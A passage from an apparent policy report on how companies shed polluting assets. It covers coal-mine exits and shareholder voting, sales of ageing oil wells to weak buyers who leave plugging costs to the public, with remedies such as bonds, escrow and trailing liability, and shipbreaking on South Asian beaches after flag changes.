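- Most shareholders care at least slightly about other people, and they weigh the cost of a clean-up as well as the damage. If most are purely selfish, selling does at least as well as voting.
- Shareholdings are small and spread over many companies. One person or family must not control the votes.
- The vote is binding, and somebody pays to put the question on the ballot.
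- Shareholders know roughly what the damage and the clean-up would cost.
- No bidder takes over the company and reverses the decision. A company that has agreed to clean up is worth less on the stock market, so a buyer who intends to go on polluting can profitably outbid that price.

The model also assumes that people's values don't change. Broccardo and colleagues concede that a public campaign to sell shares may be better at changing those values, because every famous name that joins makes news.

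Glencore asked its shareholders whether to keep its coal business or split it off, and the mining would have continued either way. They preferred to keep it, but this is weak evidence of how they would have voted on faster closures. Their main reason was cash, which suggests they might have opposed closing mines sooner.

A demerger may weaken shareholder influence further. Anglo American gave all its investors shares in Thungela and presented the freedom to sell them as an advantage. But the investors most worried about coal are probably the first to sell, which leaves Thungela with owners less likely to vote for early closure.

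### How staying can go wrong

The same inequality helps explain why a careful owner may stop being careful. A company that owns all of a mine controls it fully but also pays the whole bill, so s is 1 and the condition becomes w × D > c. With DuPont's numbers, its decision-makers would need a w above 5% to choose the clean-up. Although DuPont was a large, established company that kept its plant, it chose to save $19 million.

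Competition makes this worse. Suppose careless mining makes a profit of $30 a tonne and careful mining costs $5 a tonne more. A careful owner still earns $25 a tonne, but if the price of coal falls by $27, it loses $2 a tonne while a careless one still earns $3. The case for a careful owner staying is therefore weakest when prices are low, which is also when maintenance budgets are most at risk.

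A careful owner can do more harm in total than a buyer would, despite doing less per tonne, by keeping a mine open longer. If a buyer would do 1.5 times as much local harm per tonne but close the mine after ten years, a careful owner producing at the same rate does more local harm in total once it has run the mine for more than 15 years. For carbon dioxide, where the buyer is no worse per tonne, the careful owner does more harm as soon as it runs the mine for longer than the buyer would have.

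An owner may also say it is staying to use its influence and then never use it. This is hardest to judge in joint ventures, where a minority partner can blame the operator for every failure. Broccardo and colleagues cite research showing that influence can work. Companies reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with shareholder proposals. Those investors made specific demands, and outsiders could check the results at each plant.

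### What a company that stays should be able to show

A plan to run down mines should first give a closure date for each one, preferably a date that somebody else can enforce. BHP's permission to mine at Mt Arthur ends in June 2030, so mining beyond then would need a new approval. Glencore's plan is easier to change, since its board has kept the option of a later demerger. A takeover could also change the plan. Glencore's merger talks with Rio Tinto collapsed in 2026, according to Mining Digital's *Glencore Results*. A firm that is serious about running down a mine can promise to make any buyer accept the closure date.

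It should also publish output in tonnes, including output from businesses it has bought. Mining Digital's *What do Glencore's Restoration Methods Mean for Mining* describes Glencore's targets as cuts in thermal coal production of 15% by 2026, 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. In its own statement, Glencore applies those percentages to emissions from its whole industrial business, so they do not commit it to any particular amount of coal.

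A company's measured progress also depends on which mines it counts. Glencore's reported emissions fell by 4% in 2025, from 416.2 to 399.9 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but Glencore leaves Elk Valley out when it measures progress against its targets. Its total coal output, including steelmaking coal, rose by 9% that year, from 119.5 to 130.5 million tonnes. Much of the increase probably came from owning Elk Valley for a full year instead of half a year, which would make it largely a transfer between owners rather than new mining. Even so, a company that buys some coal mines while running down others is a successor as well as a careful owner, and its figures should cover both sets of mines.

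To show that it takes more care than likely buyers would, the firm can compare its record on methane, injuries and land restoration with theirs. To show that it has influence, the firm should list what it asked its partners or the government to change, when it asked, and what happened. If several years of requests have changed nothing, it should be able to explain why another year would be different.

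## Selling ageing wells and plants so that the clean-up is paid for

Whoever owns an oil well when it stops producing is supposed to plug it, which means removing the old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths. This usually costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Mines, refineries and chemical plants also have clean-up costs, which are often much larger. An owner can pass these costs on by selling a site before it closes, and the highest bidder may be the buyer least likely to pay for the clean-up.

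### Why a weak buyer can pay more

Suppose a well will earn another $60,000 after running costs and then cost $100,000 to plug. An owner that is certain to pay for the plugging values the well at −$40,000, so it would pay up to $40,000 to get rid of it.

A second company has few other assets and an 80% chance of going out of business or disappearing before the plugging is due. It would collect the same $60,000, but its expected plugging cost is only $20,000, because it has a 20% chance of having to pay the $100,000. The well is therefore worth $40,000 to this company.

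The two companies can agree on any price between −$40,000 and +$40,000, and together they gain $80,000. The sale doesn't make the well more productive. The $80,000 is the clean-up cost that the buyer can expect to leave to taxpayers, landowners and neighbours (80% of $100,000).

Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the damage it causes, so that liability does not deter it. Liability deters small firms less because they have less to lose by closing. Sarah Armitage, an economist at Boston University, points out in the Resources for the Future podcast interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that some operators just stop sending reports to the state, without formally going bankrupt. A well with no solvent or traceable owner is called an *orphan*, and US states have documented about 120,000.

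The standard remedy is *financial assurance*, meaning money or a guarantee that the operator provides in advance. The most common form is a *bond*, which the state can claim if the operator doesn't do the clean-up. If the buyer in the example posts a bond of B dollars and leaves without cleaning up, it loses B, so the gain from the sale falls to 0.8 × ($100,000 − B).

| Bond | Value of the well to the buyer | Joint gain from the sale |
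| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +$40,000 | $80,000 |
| $10,000 | +$32,000 | $72,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $100,000 | −$40,000 | $0 |

A small bond barely changes the deal. Even at $50,000, when the well is worth nothing to the buyer, the sale can go ahead because the seller will pay to get rid of it. Only a full bond removes the gain. (The table keeps the chance of default at 80%. In practice a larger bond would also lower that chance, because walking away would cost more.)

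A full bond still allows sales that make economic sense. If a well is worth −$40,000 to the seller and a fully bonded buyer can run it for $30,000 less, it is worth −$10,000 to the buyer. Together they gain $30,000 from the sale, all from lower running costs.

### What happened to wells after they changed hands

Environmental groups say that large oil companies sell old wells to avoid plugging them. Industry groups answer that small operators specialise in running old wells cheaply. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) looks for evidence of both in the operating histories of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. These states produce about 45% of US oil and gas.

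In a typical year, 8% of wells in the four states change operator, not counting large mergers and internal reorganisations. That is 20,000 to 30,000 transfers, or about one sale per well every 13 years, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

Wells with less expected future revenue are sold more often. A well at the 25th percentile is about 2 percentage points more likely to be sold in a given year than one at the 75th. Except among the most valuable quarter of wells, buyers are on average smaller than sellers.

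Armitage and colleagues then followed wells that were sold when they were more than 15 years old. Five years after the sale, the new operators were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged a well that was no longer producing than the operators of comparable unsold wells. The gap persisted for up to ten years.

The chance that a well is plugged depends heavily on the buyer's size. The table shows approximate differences in the chance of plugging after five years, in percentage points, compared with a well that stayed with a large firm.

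| Original owner | Kept the well | Sold it to a small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 0 | −9 |
| Medium | −3 | −9 |
| Small | −4 | −13 |

Sales between small firms show the same 9-point drop as sales from large firms to small ones. Liability avoidance by large companies cannot explain the drop when both firms are small. Perhaps the wells pass to ever weaker operators, since "small" covers a wide range, or the wells that small firms sell are the hardest to plug.

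The results on production give some support to specialisation. Sold wells produced about as much as unsold ones, and wells that went to small firms produced less but were more likely to be still running. These results fit buyers with lower running costs, though they rule out large gains in output. But liability avoidance explains why fewer *idle* wells were plugged, which lower running costs do not. A sale can have both motives, as in the example where $30,000 of the gain comes from cheaper operation and $80,000 from unpaid clean-up.

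Sellers choose which wells to sell, so the comparison is not an experiment. Armitage and colleagues controlled for past production, age, depth, region and other influences on plugging costs. They also found the same pattern in sales that closely followed a large merger. Armitage says the analysis "doesn't perfectly isolate the causal impact" of a sale. A seller may know of a damaged casing that no database records, and that well might have stayed unplugged whoever owned it.

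### Texas requires every operator to have a bond

Texas provides better evidence of cause, because the state changed its rules for every operator within a year. Until 2001 most operators could avoid a bond by paying a small annual fee. A new law made bonds or similar security compulsory from January 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its licence. The renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied, so the order in which firms came under the rule was close to random.

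Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The requirement also ended some high-cost production that may have done more harm than good. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

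In this case, leakage to other operators reduced the harm done per barrel, because the operators that left were the worst ones. Leakage usually makes an exit less beneficial.

An earlier version of the study, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), reports that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, on top of the usual turnover. Those that left during the changeover had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed, and were more than twice as likely to face plugging costs above two years' revenue. The share of departing firms that left orphan wells behind fell by about half, from 7.8%.

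The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Exits jumped in the month the rule took effect and dropped back twelve months later, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the rule. The pollution results compare several years before the law with several years after it, so something else might have contributed. Boomhower checked other changes in Texas regulation and found no obvious alternative explanation.

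The Texas bonds were often small. The basic rate was $2 per foot of depth, or about $6,600 for an average well, but an operator with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, about $505 per well. A bond that small would achieve almost nothing in the worked example. Small bonds probably did more in Texas because nearly all operators bought them from insurers, which first checked the operators' finances and safety records. Boomhower estimates that a safe operator with five wells might pay $330 a year, while a risky one might pay $2,475 and also post collateral.

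Texas's bill for orphan wells has reached a record $202 million (Cowan, 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*).

### Checking that the buyer can pay

A regulator can refuse to transfer a licence unless the buyer passes a solvency test. Alberta has one of the best-known tests, shaped by the case of a small producer called Redwater Energy.

Redwater went into receivership in 2015. Its receiver wanted to sell the 17 most productive wells to repay Redwater's lender and walk away from the rest, most of which were spent. Two lower courts allowed this. In 2016, after the first ruling, Alberta's regulator tightened its test so that, after a purchase, a buyer's estimated assets had to be at least twice its estimated clean-up costs.

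In January 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower courts by five votes to two. It held that the bankrupt producer's estate had to meet its clean-up duties before paying creditors, so the money from the good wells had to go towards cleaning up the bad ones. Alberta's Court of Appeal applied the ruling in 2022 to another bankrupt producer, Manitok Energy. A bank that lends to a buyer of old wells in Alberta therefore has a good reason to find out what the wells will cost to plug.

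The ruling decides only who gets what is left, which may be very little. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of a polluted site in Texas, quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

Solvency tests have a similar weakness because they measure a buyer's finances on one day, often many years before the clean-up. Alberta's old formula estimated assets from industry-average profits over recent years, so companies looked strongest just after a boom. In 2021 the regulator replaced the formula with a broader assessment that also considers a company's finances and the remaining life of its wells.

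### Bonds that cover the bill

A bond still pays if the buyer runs out of money, but it has to be large enough to cover the clean-up. On US federal land, bonds averaged $2,122 a well in 2019, or 3% of the average clean-up cost of $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog. The minimum bond amounts dated from 1951 and 1960.

In 2024 the government raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) listed these amounts as current in July 2026. An operator with 100 wells in a state could still meet the new minimum with $5,000 a well. In June, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the Interior Department nevertheless plans to ease the requirement.

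A seller can ask the buyer to do more than the law requires to ensure the clean-up is paid for. The best time to ask is before the sale, when the buyer still wants something from the seller.

### Saving up while the well still earns money

A *sinking fund* builds up the clean-up money gradually, usually through a fixed payment per barrel. This is easier for a small company than finding the whole sum at once, but the payments have to start early. If a well has 20,000 barrels left and will cost $100,000 to plug, the owner needs to save $5 a barrel. If the owner waits until 5,000 barrels are left, the payment rises to $20 a barrel, which may be more than the well earns.

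Many sales happen after that point. *Event Horizon*, by the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, examined two groups of wells that the private producer KP Kauffman had taken over. It estimated that, at the time of transfer, the wells could barely generate cash and were years past the date when they could have funded their own clean-up. No payment per barrel can cover that shortfall, so the money has to come from the seller or from the buyer's other business.

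A fund can also fall short if production stops early, so a regulator may want a bond for the rest of the clean-up cost while the fund is growing. The money should be out of the company's reach. Nigeria's Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 requires oil companies to pay into a clean-up fund held in escrow at an unaffiliated financial institution.

### Setting money aside at the sale

In an *escrow* arrangement, an independent third party holds money until the clean-up is done. When a site is sold, this money can come out of the sale price, or from the seller if the price is close to zero.

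Apache, which later sold the Texas wells to Slant, did something similar when it sold its shallow-water fields in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013 for $3.75 billion. Fieldwood provided letters of credit and set up trust accounts that received a share of the fields' profits. It went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020. In its accounts for 2021, Apache estimated that it might have to pay about $1.2 billion to clean up the fields it had sold, and expected to recover about $740 million of that, or roughly 60%, from the security. But the trust accounts depended on profits, so they filled slowly when oil prices were low, which was also when Fieldwood was most likely to fail.

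In March 2025, Shell completed the sale of its whole onshore subsidiary in Nigeria to Renaissance, so the old clean-up obligations stayed with the subsidiary under its new owner. When Shell announced the deal in 2024, it said it would lend up to $1.2 billion at completion. It planned to provide up to $1.3 billion more over the following years, partly for gas development and partly for the subsidiary's share of certain clean-up costs.

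These loans give Shell a reason to care whether Renaissance survives. But they protect the public less than escrow would, because the borrower has to repay them and money Shell has only promised to lend is not yet available for clean-up. A fully funded Nigerian clean-up account whose balance anyone could check would protect the public better.

Shell still faces legal claims after the sale. In June 2025 the High Court in London allowed two Niger Delta communities, Ogale and Bille, to proceed with claims against Shell and its former subsidiary over old oil spills. A full trial is due in 2027.

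### Calling former owners back

Under *trailing liability*, former owners must pay for the clean-up if later owners cannot. In the worked example, a seller with trailing liability would expect to pay 80% of the $100,000 clean-up cost after the buyer defaults. Even if the buyer pays the full $40,000 for the well, the seller loses $40,000 overall, the same as if it had kept the well. Trailing liability therefore removes the incentive to find a weak buyer, as long as the seller itself stays solvent. It also gives the seller a reason to demand bonds or escrow from the buyer, as Apache did.

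Australia adopted trailing liability after an expensive failure. In 2016 Woodside sold the Northern Endeavour, a ship that produced oil in the Timor Sea, to a small company, Northern Oil & Gas Australia. The safety regulator stopped production in July 2019, the owner collapsed within months, and the federal government took over the ship and its wells.

The government then imposed a levy of 48 Australian cents a barrel on offshore producers to recover its costs, so companies that had nothing to do with the sale helped to pay them. A 2021 law allows the government to order former owners to clean up, but only if they left the project in or after January 2021, so it does not apply to Woodside's sale.

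**The United States** has had trailing liability in the Gulf of Mexico for much longer, which makes former owners responsible for clean-up obligations that arose before they sold. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), and the total clean-up bill is about $35–41 billion. The bureau acknowledges that larger companies often transfer fields near the end of their lives to smaller, less experienced ones.

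Fieldwood's second bankruptcy tested the rule. Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan* reports that Shell and other former owners objected to Fieldwood's plan to abandon fields, and argued that the companies emerging from bankruptcy would be too poor to pay for new environmental damage. Davis Polk's *Fieldwood Energy emerges from chapter 11 bankruptcy* says the final plan took effect in August 2021, after settlements with the government and several former owners.

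Trailing liability does not guarantee prompt clean-up. Cox Operating, another Gulf producer, filed for bankruptcy in May 2023. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2025) confirmed that Cox had failed to clean up sites within the required year after its leases expired. A bankruptcy court let a company with no offshore experience buy some of the assets. The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy reports in *Cox legacy operations continue to dominate the violations list* (2026) that the contractor now running 154 of the old Cox platforms had 12% of the Gulf's platforms but 52% of its safety and environmental violations in 2026 up to July. These platforms are old and produce almost nothing, so the contractor inherited part of the problem. According to the blog, Cox had 435 platforms in June 2023, and official data show that none were removed from 2023 to 2025.

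### The dispute over the Gulf rule

In 2015 the US government's audit office found that bonds and similar security covered less than 8% of the Gulf's clean-up costs, mainly because the government had often waived them. A 2024 rule meant to correct this would have required new security, $6.9 billion in total, from companies that had neither an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) nor reserves worth at least three times their clean-up bill. It would not have taken the financial strength of former owners into account.

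The government has not fully implemented the 2024 rule, and a lawsuit against it is on hold, according to National Law Review's *BOEM Proposes Amendments to Its 2024 Offshore Financial Assurance Rule* (2026). In March 2026 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management proposed a replacement that would lower the required credit rating by three steps, to BB−. A current owner would need no extra security if a former owner met that standard. Where security was still necessary, the amount would have a 50% chance of covering the full clean-up cost, down from 70%. The bureau expects this to reduce the burden on companies by about $6.2 billion.

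There is a reasonable case for counting former owners when deciding what guarantee a buyer must provide. If a strong former owner must pay when the buyer fails, a second guarantee ties up money that could go into clean-up or production. But the buyer has less reason to be careful when another company guarantees its bill, and a former owner that is strong now may be weak in fifteen years. Former owners are also not responsible for platforms that the buyer adds. The bureau attributes the recent growth in losses to sites with no former owner who can be made to pay.

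Public comments on the rule closed on 15 May 2026 (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*). In July the Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus, which critics said reversed reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new Marine Minerals Administration (Smith, 2026, *Critical minerals management on the federal seabed*) is now responsible for offshore energy and would have to finish the rule.

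### What the industry objects to

One objection to requiring bonds is that they cost too much. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management estimates that its proposal to roll back the 2024 financial assurance rule would save about $485 million a year. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, a trade group, said the 2024 rule would have disproportionately burdened smaller offshore producers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

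A high premium may accurately reflect a high risk of default, in which case it stops only the sales that it should stop. But Armitage notes that small firms may also pay more because insurers know little about them, and then a bond could prevent useful sales. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In New Mexico, Emerick criticised a plan for larger bonds as a theoretical model and questioned whether the insurance market could deliver it (*Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, 2025). A regulator can test that by asking insurers for quotes before setting the amounts, and can phase in the requirement over several years.

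Requiring a bond can make wells close early, but mostly those with risky owners. Suppose a well earns $6,000 a year and needs a $100,000 bond. At a 2% annual premium, the bond costs $2,000 a year and the well stays open. At 10%, it costs $10,000 and the owner loses $4,000 a year. A safer operator could still buy the well and run it at a profit, which is roughly what happened in Texas.

When Texas brought in its bonds, 6% of its producing firms left, or roughly 320 of about 5,300. One newspaper column had warned that the bonds could put thousands of "Mom and Pop operators" out of business. The firms that left had worse records on average, although some were probably careful firms that could not get an affordable bond.

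**Other money already pays for the clean-up.** In IPAA (2026), a joint letter on the Gulf rule, the trade group and its allies argue that earlier federal law already protected taxpayers from almost all of the cost. The producers' association TIPRO (2023) says that Texas always meant bonds to cover only part of the cost of plugging orphan wells, and that industry fees and taxes cover most of the rest. A shared fund does get wells plugged, but it doesn't reduce the $80,000 gain in the worked example, because the buyer that walks away pays no more than anyone else. Careful firms therefore pay for careless ones, as they did in Australia.

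**Some wells are not worth plugging.** In *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, Raimi and Cilento (2026) found that clean-up cost more than the benefit of stopping methane leaks in 75–80% of the few cases with measurements. The comparison leaves out other benefits, such as cleaner groundwater. Their result supports plugging the worst wells first, but it doesn't justify letting owners avoid paying for clean-up, because they would then have no incentive to find out which wells are leaking.

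### Warning signs in a deal

The most useful check is to compare what the assets will still earn with what they will cost to clean up. In New Mexico more than 3,000 wells on state and private land have expected clean-up costs far above their future revenue, according to the New Mexico Legislature. If such a well is for sale, the parties should be able to say where the missing money will come from. These signs also deserve an explanation:

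- The price is close to zero, or the seller is paying the buyer. This can be perfectly proper if the payment goes into escrow for the clean-up. It is worrying if the buyer can spend it.
- The buyer is a new company that owns nothing else, and its parent will not guarantee the clean-up.
- The package includes many idle wells, as Apache's sale to Slant did. The seller could plug some of them first, or keep them.
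- The clean-up estimate is well below what the regulator or neighbouring operators have actually paid per well.
- The buyer has a long list of idle wells already and plugs only a handful each year.
- The seller has asked the regulator to waive or reduce a bond so that the deal can close.

A seller can test whether a buyer's offer depends on avoiding the clean-up by asking for a bid that includes a bond for the full clean-up cost. A buyer that can run the wells more cheaply should still be interested at a lower price. If the buyer no longer wants the wells at any price the seller could reasonably accept, most of its original offer probably relied on not paying for the clean-up.

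## Retiring a ship without sending it to a beach

Closing an old oil well costs money, but the owner of an old ship can sell it for millions of dollars. Steel makes up 75–85% of a typical ship's weight, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2025). Ships also contain asbestos, oil, mercury and other hazardous materials, and the yards that offer the highest prices often spend the least on handling them safely.

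Almost every ship ends up at a breaking yard, so the owner's choice of yard matters most. When an owner picks a better yard, the other yards have one ship fewer to break. They may bid slightly more for the next one, which could lead a few other owners to retire ships earlier. But high freight rates are keeping old ships in service at present, according to GMS's *Global Ship Recycling Market Insights* (2026), a market report from a large buyer of old ships, so this leakage is probably small.

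The most complete public figures come from a campaign group, NGO Shipbreaking Platform. Its *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) counts 321 ships, 214 of them scrapped in South Asia. Three beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan took 85% of the world's scrapped tonnage. Eleven workers died in South Asian yards in 2025, about one for every 19 ships scrapped there, and at least 62 were injured.

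### From the last cargo to the beach

The owner often sells to a *cash buyer*, a dealer that buys old ships for cash and resells them to scrapping yards. The price depends on the ship's *light displacement tonnage* (LDT), roughly its weight when empty. The owner gets its money without signing a contract with the yard.

The ship may then get a new name and a new flag. The tanker Maran Centaurus became the Ekta, for example, and the gas carrier HL Ras Laffan became the Rasi. A ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered and is subject to that country's rules. A *flag of convenience* is the flag of a country that has little connection with the owner and usually supervises ships lightly. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform lists Comoros, Palau and St Kitts and Nevis as common choices for a last voyage.

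The Seapeak Asia belonged to Seapeak, a gas-shipping company controlled by a US private equity firm. The ship flew the Spanish flag until September 2025, then switched to the flag of the Bahamas, and in December to that of St Kitts and Nevis. By January 2026 it was on a beach in Chattogram, Bangladesh. If it had kept its Spanish flag, EU law would have required Seapeak to scrap it at an approved yard, and there are none in South Asia. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform infers from the timing that the changes "appear designed" to avoid that law, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

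At the end of the voyage, the crew runs the ship onto a mudflat. *Beaching* means breaking up a ship there, between the high and low tide lines, where oil and heavy metals can escape into the sea. Local sources said the Seapeak Asia struck and killed two workers as it came ashore at night.

### What a beach pays for one ship

The Visakha, a container ship of 8,128 LDT, arrived at Gadani in Pakistan on 30 August 2026. The table applies the prices GMS published nine days later. Turkey, the main approved destination for large ships, was paying $262–284 per LDT depending on ship type, and the table uses the top of that range.

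| Where the ship goes | Price per LDT | Value of the ship | Gain over Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | $535 | $4.35 million | $2.04 million |
| Bangladesh | $510 | $4.15 million | $1.84 million |
| India | $495 | $4.02 million | $1.72 million |
| Turkey | $284 | $2.31 million | – |

The original owner would not get the whole difference, because the cash buyer takes a margin and the voyage costs money. But changing the flag often costs only a few thousand euros, according to PortNews, well under 1% of the gain.

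PortNews also reports the Commission's estimate that owners can earn up to €3 million more per ship in South Asia. The Visakha's $2 million is consistent with that, but at current prices the difference for the largest ships would exceed the estimate. The owner of a tanker of about 40,000 LDT would earn almost $9 million more in Bangladesh than in Turkey.

The price difference changes quickly. In December 2025, around the time the Seapeak Asia went for scrap, GMS's *Global Ship Recycling Market Insights* put tankers at $430 per LDT in Bangladesh and $280 in Turkey, a gap of $150. By September 2026 the gap was at least $216.

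Lower safety and environmental costs explain only part of why South Asian yards pay more for old ships. The European Commission also points to South Asian builders' strong demand for steel and to mills that reroll old plates, which is cheaper than the recycling methods most other countries use. Even a South Asian yard with excellent safety standards might therefore outbid a Turkish one. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the price gap would remain if South Asian yards met such standards.

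### Whether certified yards are safer

The shipping industry says that many South Asian yards have improved. Loosley (2026), who heads the shipping association BIMCO, writes in *Why are 110 certified Indian ship recycling yards frozen out by Brussels?* that more than 110 Indian yards hold certificates of compliance with the Hong Kong Convention, the UN shipping agency's treaty on ship recycling. BIMCO's *What's happening in ship recycling?* (2026) dates the improvements at Alang, India's main shipbreaking beach, to 2012 and says that three yards in Pakistan recently received certificates too.

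According to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, the Indian certificates are private, and the Indian government had not authorised any yards under the Convention by February 2026. This is consistent with BIMCO's account, which mentions delays in Indian authorisations.

Certification is also widespread in Bangladesh, where 23 of 31 yards have it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nine Killed in Toxic Gas Accident at HKC-Certified Shipbreaking Yard*. On 14 August 2026, workers at one of the certified yards, Ferdous Steel, cut into a ballast tank on the Rasi and released hydrogen sulphide, which killed nine people. A month earlier, inspectors had taken legal action against the yard over repeated safety failures, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Nine shipbreaking workers killed in Bangladesh*. A government inquiry later found shortcomings in supervision and gas testing.

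In an earlier accident, an explosion at another certified yard killed at least six workers in September 2024 (Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2024)).

These accidents show that a certificate does not guarantee safety, but they don't show whether certified yards are safer than others. Comparing them would require accident rates for each yard, per ship or per hour worked. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, counted 84 accidents and 15 deaths in the country's yards between June 2025 and August 2026. A third of the accidents happened at one yard, KR Steel, so yards may differ a great deal. BIMCO's recycling alliance is considering a system for sharing accident reports but wants them anonymised, so the reports would not help a shipowner choose a yard.

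Approved yards have accidents too. The shipbreaking town of Aliağa in Turkey had three fatal accidents in the months before February 2026, one of them at an EU-approved yard. The municipality also found illegal dumps containing 15,000 tons of hazardous waste from the industry. The European Commission says it lacks the data to measure how much its rules have improved health or reduced pollution.

The environmental case against beaching is easier to make, because a yard with a sealed floor and drains can catch a spill before it reaches the sea, which is much harder on a mudflat. In June 2026, heavy fuel oil from one Indian yard spread far enough to be visible 10 kilometres away, according to campaigners quoted in The Maritime Executive's *NGO Says EU Approval of Indian Scrappers Would Set a Double Standard*.

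In 2026 the Commission proposed adding two Alang yards, Shree Ram Vessel Scrap and YSI Recyclers, to the EU's list of approved facilities. Shipowners argued that both had passed extensive inspections. The global union federation IndustriALL also backed the proposal in *Fair recognition for progress in Indian yards* (2026). *EU Parliament objects inclusion of two Indian ship recycling facilities* (Silva, 2026) reports that European recyclers opposed it because the yards use beaching. On 25 November the European Parliament voted to object to the proposal, which now appears to be failing, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Votes to Reject Indian Scrap Yards Despite Last-Minute Industry Push* (2026).

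If the two yards meet the EU's standards, approving them would let owners sell their ships legally at close to South Asian prices and give them less reason to change flags. It would also take business from Turkish and European yards that have already paid for better equipment. The decision should depend mainly on whether the yards can contain pollution on a tidal beach, which inspectors can check.

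### Four sets of rules and the ways round them

| Rule | Ships it covers | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basel Convention's export ban | Ships that become waste in an OECD country | No export to a country outside the OECD |
| EU Ship Recycling Regulation | Ships with an EU flag | Breaking at a yard on the EU's list |
| Hong Kong Convention | Ships and yards of the countries that have joined | An inventory of hazardous materials, a final survey and an authorised yard |
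| UAE Ship Recycling Regulation | Ships leaving UAE waters for scrapping | No beaching |

The Basel ban, in force since 2019, bars a group of mostly rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. A ship becomes waste when its owner intends to scrap it, as Haynes Boone's *Three's a Regulatory Crowd* (2025) explains. An owner can therefore wait until the ship is in international waters to announce the plan to scrap it, or claim that the ship will keep trading.

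The Harrier, a ship belonging to the cash buyer Wirana, drifted off the Norwegian coast, and the authorities would not let it leave without permission. According to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *NOK 7 million fine issued in the Harrier case*, Wirana's chief financial officer then made a fictitious agreement to use the ship off Africa, when it was on its way to be scrapped. The deception failed partly because the ship had got into trouble near the coast.

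Whether the EU regulation covers a ship depends on its flag, which the owner can change. According to the European Commission, about 13% of the world's ships had an EU flag in 2023, but less than 7% of the ships scrapped that year did. If EU-flagged ships retired at the same rate as others, roughly half of the ones that retired had left the EU's registers before being scrapped. The true share could be lower if the EU fleet is younger than average.

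Stopping late flag changes would solve only part of the problem. The Maritime Executive's *Study* reports campaigners' figures for 706 ships with EU flags or EU owners that were scrapped between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 345 went to South Asian beaches, and 102 of the 706 had dropped an EU flag shortly before scrapping. Even if all 102 went to those beaches, they would be less than a third of the ships beached there. Most of the other beached ships probably had non-EU flags already, so the regulation never covered them.

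The overall improvement also looks small. South Asia took about 74% of the volume of large EU-flagged and EU-owned ships in 2009, and 66% of the tonnage in the campaigners' 2019–2025 figures. The two figures measure ship size differently, so the comparison is rough.

**The Hong Kong Convention** took effect on 26 June 2025. Its 24 members then included Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Turkey, according to the UN shipping agency (IMO 2025). The convention covers far more ships than the EU regulation but does not ban beaching. Owners can avoid some of its requirements by registering a ship in a country that has not joined. A ship that complies with the convention may still break the Basel ban if it leaves a rich country for Bangladesh, because governments have not settled how the two treaties interact.

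**The UAE's ban** took effect in the same month. It applies to ships leaving the country's waters, so owners cannot avoid it by changing flags. But, as under the Basel ban, an owner can say that the ship is leaving to carry cargo. UAE owners sent 17 ships to South Asian beaches in 2025, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform. That figure covers the whole year, and some of those ships may never have been in UAE waters, so it does not show how often owners broke the new rule.

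### When the seller stays liable

English courts came close to deciding whether a shipowner's agent can be liable for a death in a breaking yard. In March 2018 Khalil Mollah fell to his death while dismantling the tanker Ekta in Chattogram. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK) rather than the yard. Maran (UK), an English company, had provided shipbroking services to the tanker's manager. The manager and the registered owner were both Liberian companies, as Wikborg Rein's *Ship recycling* (2021) explains.

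A company is not normally liable in English law for harm that someone else causes, although there are exceptions. Maran (UK) asked the courts to throw the case out without a trial, arguing that it had only followed standard practice because nearly all ships went to South Asia. The High Court judge replied that an inherently dangerous practice is not acceptable just because almost everybody follows it, according to Tug Technology & Business' *UK High Court owner has duty of care in scrapping related death*.

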